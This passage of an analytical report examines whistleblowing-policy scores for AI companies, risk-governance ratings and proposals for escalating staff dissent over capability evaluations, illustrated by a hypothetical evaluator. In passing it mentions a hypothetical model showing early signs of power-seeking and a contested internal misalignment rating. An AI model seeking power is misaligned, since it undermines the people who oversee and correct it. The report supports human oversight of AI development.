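| AI safety provisions | 22 of 40 | 5.5 |
| **Overall** | | **5.4** |

Because the dimensions have different numbers of items, an item about AI safety counts twice as much as one about reporting channels. This weighting is defensible, but it accounts for nearly all of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. If every item counted equally, Anthropic would have 170 points out of 290 and OpenAI 169.

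Google would have 171. The institute gave Google 10 on all four AI safety items but printed their average as 9, the figure from the winter edition. With the correct average, Google's overall score would be 5.8, the highest of any company. xAI's item scores also produce an overall score of 1.2, not the published 1.0. These mistakes are small, but the order of the top three companies depends on them.

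### How far the scores can be trusted

AIWI and the institute sometimes reached different conclusions about the same OpenAI policy. The institute gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while AIWI found no explicit commitment to one. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answer that staff can report to a board member. AIWI welcomed the compliance team's larger role, since lawyers who receive complaints have a duty to protect the company, but the institute lowered OpenAI's mark for having an impartial recipient for complaints from 6 to 3.

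Google's overall score rose from 4.9 to 5.6, even though the company told the institute that its policies had not changed since the previous year. Its mark for anonymous two-way communication fell from 10 to 0, and its mark for qualified, independent investigators rose from 5 to 10. Google's public documents may have changed, but it seems more likely that the scorers interpreted similar evidence differently. A half-point rise from one edition to the next is therefore weak evidence that a company has improved.

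At least one zero looks wrong. The institute gave xAI no points for protecting staff who report breaches of its safety framework, although xAI promised that protection in the version then in force. The table cites only xAI's 2025 survey answers, so the scorers may have overlooked the framework.

Meta's score has a different weakness, because one of its two listed sources is a harassment policy. That policy does not show that hotline staff could follow an argument about laboratory troubleshooting, though the hotline it describes may otherwise be good.

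### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

AIWI has focused on getting companies to publish their policies at all, and announced its Publish Your Policies campaign on July 30, 2025. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists more than 30 backers, including Transparency International and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Another backer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is on the index's expert panel, and AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality. The campaign and the index are therefore not fully independent.

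AIWI sorts companies into three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses little beyond the fact that it has a policy. At Level 1, outsiders can read the policy and its procedures. At Level 2, the company also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as how many reports it resolved and whether the people who made them were satisfied.

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, before the campaign began, and Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. No company had reached Level 2 when AIWI reviewed Anthropic's policy. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no other published policies among the nine companies it graded. Meta told the institute that its full policy is available to all its personnel and that its public code of conduct summarizes the policy. The institute names Microsoft, which it did not grade, among the large companies that publish annual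 whistleblowing statistics.

The campaign makes a strong argument that these policies contain no trade secrets, so publishing them would do a company little harm. Publication also lets prospective employees compare companies before signing a contract. However, publication has only a small effect on the index's quality score. Accessibility is one of eight items in one of five dimensions, so publishing a secret policy would add at most a quarter of a point. In winter 2025, Google had the highest quality score of any company without a public policy.

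### SaferAI's ratings of risk governance

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates whole safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analyzing risks, treating risks, and governing the whole process. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a company gets 0 percent on a criterion its framework does not mention and 100 percent for exemplary measures.

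In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent overall, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Most of these companies have rewritten their frameworks since then, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

Internal challenge falls mainly under governance, which covers clear responsibility for risks, independent oversight, a safety-oriented culture and disclosure. A company's overall percentage is a poor guide to how it treats dissent, because writing better capability thresholds could raise the score even if staff had no new way to question a finding.

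The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, but its panel decides the grades. The panel's comments are more useful here than the grades. The panel objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends ending that power. The panel also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. Both criticisms concern whether advisers can stop a decision, but Ruth's first problem is how to reach those advisers with her objection.

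### What nobody has measured

A good policy helps only if staff use it. OpenAI's new policy was probably already in force when two employees emailed executives about unmonitored tests. A promise to acknowledge formal reports within two days would not have changed the reply they reportedly got about the release schedule.

A company can also publish little and still take staff concerns into account. Google had the lowest quality score of these five companies in summer 2025, but it says it limited Bard's release two years earlier because of internal debates.

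To tell how well a channel works, an assessor would need to know how many people use it, how quickly they get answers, what happens to them afterward and whether their colleagues trust it. The institute scores companies on whether they regularly measure such things, and all nine got 0. It scores response times on what companies promise and has no figures on actual response times. It learns of retaliation only when a case becomes public.

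AIWI has come closest to measuring whether staff trust these channels. It interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than outright dismissal. A former insider said that managers would automatically find out if someone took training on how to report. AIWI does not give the number of people it interviewed or break down its results by company, so readers cannot tell from these accounts whether staff at Anthropic trust their channel more than staff at Meta trust theirs.

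Figures on how often staff use these channels would probably be worth having. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. But the finding is a good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company.

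OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, after the index had stopped collecting evidence. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two co-authors, 2026) presents the dismissals as proof that companies cannot do so. Koch, who leads AIWI, is a campaigner as well as an assessor. The article reports that one of the three, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies punishing anyone for being outspoken about safety.

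The institute gives recent evidence about culture twice the weight of older evidence, so the next edition's panel will have to decide how to treat this dispute. OpenAI's policy score, which is 10 out of 10 for its written ban on retaliation, would not need to change even if the three researchers were right.

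## Proposals for recording and escalating dissent

Even at the company with the best-rated whistleblowing policy, Ruth could get no answer to her two pages. Researchers have proposed several arrangements that might get her an answer. Most are borrowed from banks, regulators and other organizations that manage serious risks, and few were designed for a dissenting evaluator.

### Three lines of defense and an internal auditor

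Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explained how an AI company could adopt a model that is standard in finance and aviation. It divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

- The first line builds the products and manages the risks they create. At an AI company this means researchers, product teams and their managers.
- The second line consists of risk, legal and compliance staff, who support the first line and challenge its work.
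- The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the other two and reports to the board.

Ruth, an evaluator who reports to a research lead, is in the first line of defense, so when she objects she is arguing with her own management. If she were in the second line, challenging the finding would be her job. Schuett would generally give that job to a separate risk team, because a company's existing safety and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

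The auditors matter more for Ruth because they report directly to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggested that auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. An auditor who heard Ruth's team lead dismiss the forty questions might report that nobody had checked his reason. The auditor would only have to tell the board how far to trust the people who concluded that the model doesn't cross the threshold, without deciding whether it does.

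Auditors normally work from a plan that the board has approved, so they would not automatically look into a single objection. Schuett also wants them to be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model seeks power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could take the case to the board, which could raise it with management. The proposal would get Ruth's objection into a written report and in front of directors, but it would not require anyone to reply to her or inform the public.

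Most large technology companies already have internal auditors, but Schuett found that they often neglect the risks AI poses to society. He found no sign of internal auditors at the specialized AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) scored five companies on whether internal audit took part in AI governance. One got 25 percent and the other four got zero. Microsoft, which was not among the five, subjects its framework to internal audit.

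Executives would probably object first to the delay. Schuett concedes that auditors might have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4 and delayed its release by weeks or months, on top of the six months the company had already spent on safety work. He replies that haste is expensive too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example shows the risk of embarrassment more than danger, and it will not persuade a company that expects to get away with a rushed test.

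Some audits cause much less delay than others. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) estimated that auditing a model's capabilities is expensive and directly delays releases. Auditing governance, including escalation routes and the power to override findings, costs less, and the results stay valid for longer. A company could therefore check fairly cheaply whether it handles objections properly, even if it could not afford to have auditors repeat Ruth's test. However, Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit might miss two or three of them.

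There is little evidence that these proposals reduce risk. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75 percent said their organizations followed the three-lines model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model works. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, although their perceptions may not reflect an actual decline. Senior executives can also informally influence auditors who are formally independent, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

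### A chief risk officer and a board committee

In Schuett's design, a chief risk officer leads the company's risk management and reports both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. If Ruth persuaded this officer, her objection could go into the next report to the directors even if the chief executive disagreed. Otherwise, it would probably go no further than the officer, and the design gives her no right to a written reason for the rejection.

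Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest equivalent at an AI developer to a chief risk officer in the second line. But that officer approves determinations together with the chief executive, while a chief risk officer would challenge those determinations. The Future of Life Institute scored the five companies on whether they had people who could advise and challenge management on risk. The highest score was 75 percent, two companies got 25 percent, and two got zero.

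*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about outside evaluators who work inside a company, considers requiring these evaluators to share their findings with a senior safety employee, such as Anthropic's officer, but warns that escalation to a single employee is not enough. Taking concerns further up requires clear thresholds and a working oversight body, and people may disagree about when a concern is serious enough to escalate.

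A board risk committee, a small group of directors who set aside time for risk, could be the body that considers objections. Regulators took much more interest in such committees after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest example among AI developers. In the institute's 2025 scores for board committees that oversee risk decisions, one company, presumably OpenAI, got 90 percent, another got 25 percent, and three got zero. But a committee can only consider objections that somebody brings to it, and OpenAI's framework does not guarantee that anyone will.

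Directors may also be unable to judge what they receive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes solving this with a board of technical experts who have binding authority over major decisions. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it appointed Christiano, but no board can include an expert on every subject that staff might dispute.

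Directors without that expertise can still help by asking whether anyone independent has looked at the objection, what it would take to settle it, and what happens if the company is wrong. But they may not act on the answers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers and expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

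### A panel, and someone to speak for the critic

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report dissent from channels that try to resolve it. Leaders have little obligation to respond to a report, but a resolution process has to reach a conclusion. Government agencies tend to use resolution processes for technical disputes like Ruth's.

This proposal is modeled on the Differing Professional Opinions process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which an employee might use to report a possible safety failure at a power plant. A panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel from the internal audit team. In Ruth's case, the panel would also need a biologist. Of these designs, this one would do the most to get her a considered answer, because the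 panel would have to reach a view on the forty questions.

A surrogate could represent the employee before the panel so that she could stay anonymous. An ombudsperson, a neutral official who hears staff concerns in confidence, has a similar role. An ombudsperson could help Ruth earlier, by working out with her whether she was alleging a breach or disputing a judgment. An outside adviser could do the same, but Ruth would need the company's permission to show them the test.

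A surrogate would not hide who had rerun the questions, and speaking through someone else may also have drawbacks. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI agent that rephrased junior members' private objections and posted them to the group. The juniors felt less ownership of what the agent posted, and senior members often discounted messages they knew an AI had written. A human surrogate might do better, but Ruth should at least approve the wording.

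Fear of retaliation has deterred government employees from using dissent channels, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, and retaliation has occasionally occurred even though most agencies forbid it. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that US states do not consistently protect private employees' speech when it is part of their job, so an employer can argue that a safety researcher's warnings were routine work. A company that made written objections part of Ruth's duties might therefore unintentionally weaken her legal position. It could partly offset this by promising in her contract not to punish her for filing them.

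None of the seven companies' frameworks appears to provide for a panel, a surrogate or an ombudsperson. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy with a statement that "rigorous debate" is essential to safe AI. The policy's expert review comes closest to these mechanisms, but it appears to offer no appeal.

### A minority statement with each determination

All these designs depend on Ruth finding the right person. A minority statement would instead accompany the finding she disputes, much as a dissenting opinion accompanies a court's judgment.

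The most specific proposal is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out 28 criteria for the reports that companies publish with their models, and was developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under one criterion, a report must state explicitly whether there was any notable disagreement over how to interpret the results. For full credit, the company must also summarize the disagreement and explain how it responded, for example by asking independent experts or telling senior leaders before deployment. If there was no disagreement, the company must explain how it would have handled one.

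McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model answer for an invented company. Three of the eight core members of its safety team dispute the risk rating, and one wants four to six more weeks of test attacks on the safeguards. Three outside experts review both sides for three days and support the majority, two to one. After two more days, the chief executive and the chief safety officer decide to keep the rating, add monitoring and bring forward the next evaluation. The company shares both positions with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. A fictional example cannot show that such a process works, but this one shows that a company could describe a serious dispute in two paragraphs without naming anyone.

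Another criterion requires companies to report what happened when they varied the test conditions, or to admit that they did not try. In the invented results, the model's score rises from 47.3 to 63.7 percent when it has better tools, higher limits and several attempts. The criterion would help Ruth even if nobody mentioned her disagreement, because the company would have to publish something much like her rerun.

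No developer appears to routinely attach minority statements to its determinations. Anthropic's pilot report came closest, with its signed staff review. Claude's review disclosed that Anthropic's misalignment rating was contested internally, which probably met STREAM's minimum for disclosure, though STREAM covers a different risk.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a broader record for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor, which does not yet exist, would read the full record. The public would learn who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. They would not see the challengers' names, but they would see the name of any executive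 who overrode a warning. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in its adoption.

Company lawyers are likely to dislike both proposals. If someone used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would ask for Ruth's statement first, and a leak could put it in the newspapers before any court saw it. Staff might then raise their doubts only by phone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly warns that sending concerns to outside bodies could increase a developer's legal and reputational risks.

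Staff write down their concerns whether or not there is a procedure. The two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring sent emails that reporters saw. A formal process would at least record the company's reasons alongside the concerns. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a reviewer should judge the decision and not its outcome, so that the record protects an executive who made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. It would not protect one who ignored a warning without giving a reason. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith suggests that a careful reply could also help a company in court.

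This argument works for companies that have good answers. Others would have to either give a weak reason in writing or do what Ruth asked, and the requirement is partly meant to force that choice. But an executive who feared every written objection might hold back a safe and useful model. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this kind of danger when they mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company leave dangerous details out of the report and give them to an independent body, which would confirm in the report that it had seen them.

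The proposals differ in how much they would do for a single objection:

| Proposal | Recorded? | Answered? | Sent to the board? | Made public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | If auditors examine it | No | Yes, in the auditors' report | No |
| Chief risk officer | If the officer reports it | No | If the officer agrees | No |
| Board risk committee | If it hears of it | No | Once somebody raises it | No |
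| Panel with surrogate and appeal | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Minority statement under STREAM | Yes | The company explains how it dealt with it | Not necessarily | Yes, in summary |
| Decision record | Yes | A missing reason counts against the company | Not necessarily | Only that a challenge occurred |

### An illustration: Ruth's one-page statement

The following procedure is an illustration that combines parts of these proposals. No developer appears to use it.

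1. Before the chief executive decides, anyone who worked on the assessment may file one page. It identifies the disputed finding, gives the evidence, asks for something specific and states what would change the author's mind.
2. The chief executive, or a deputy who did not draft the assessment, replies in writing within five working days.
3. The author has two working days to mark the objection resolved or unresolved.
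4. The company secretary sends every unresolved statement, with the reply, to the board's safety committee. Nobody edits or summarizes them.
5. The company publishes the number of objections still unresolved when it releases the model.

Suppose the full test has 200 questions, so the warning score of 70 percent is 140 correct answers. The model answered 128 correctly, or 64 percent. Ruth reran 40 questions with more time and the better search tool, which added six correct answers and brought the total to 134. If rerunning the other 160 the same way added six more, the model would reach the warning score. Ruth asks the company to rerun those 160 and writes that she will withdraw her objection if the total stays below 140.

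The deputy might reply that Ruth chose the forty questions because the model had run out of time on them, so the rest would probably improve much less. That is a good answer, and she might accept it. He might instead reply that no novice would have her setup. Ruth could then point out that the company's tests are supposed to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and mark the objection unresolved.

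The committee now has two pages to read, and a director who knows no biology can ask how long it would take to rerun 160 questions. If the answer is two days, the company will struggle to justify not doing it. If the rerun gave a total of 137, Ruth's objection would fail by the standard she set herself, while a total of 142 would mean that the company had nearly released the model on the basis of a bad test. The committee could also do nothing, and the release would go ahead, because an unresolved objection does not block it.

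The procedure takes at most seven working days, and other reviews can continue in the meantime. It would have fitted between OpenAI's August announcement about pacing and Astra's release. Some decisions cannot wait that long, so a company should be free to pause a model or add safeguards at once and deal with objections afterward. Formal procedures can be much faster. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run over an imminent danger, and suggests that the person might have to justify the halt in a report within the hour.

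A harder problem is that objections may become routine, especially if staff file thirty for every model. The one-page limit and the requirement to ask for something specific should discourage some weaker ones. Some routine dissent is desirable, though. Airlines train junior crew members to speak up because their silence has contributed to accidents.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite the Catholic Church, which for centuries paid a "devil's advocate" to argue against every candidate for sainthood. After the Church abolished the office in 1983, it created saints faster than ever. The increase might show that even a scripted objection restrains people, but a pope who wanted more saints would have had reason both to abolish the office and to approve more candidates.

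Whether an objection carries weight probably depends on whether anyone responds to it. In the experiment with AI agents, ignored interventions could make things worse for the minority they were meant to help. A company that collected statements of dissent and answered none of them might therefore do more harm than one that never asked for them. The paper on the experiment recommended that groups register counterpoints before they close a decision.

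Publishing a count of unresolved objections also carries risks. The count would be too low if a manager pressed Ruth to mark her objection resolved, and too high if a stubborn colleague refused to accept any answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most revealing number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, and a company could publish that beside the unresolved total. A count of one might identify Ruth to her colleagues. A yearly total for the whole company would protect her better, but readers of the system card could no longer tell whether anyone had disputed the finding for that model.
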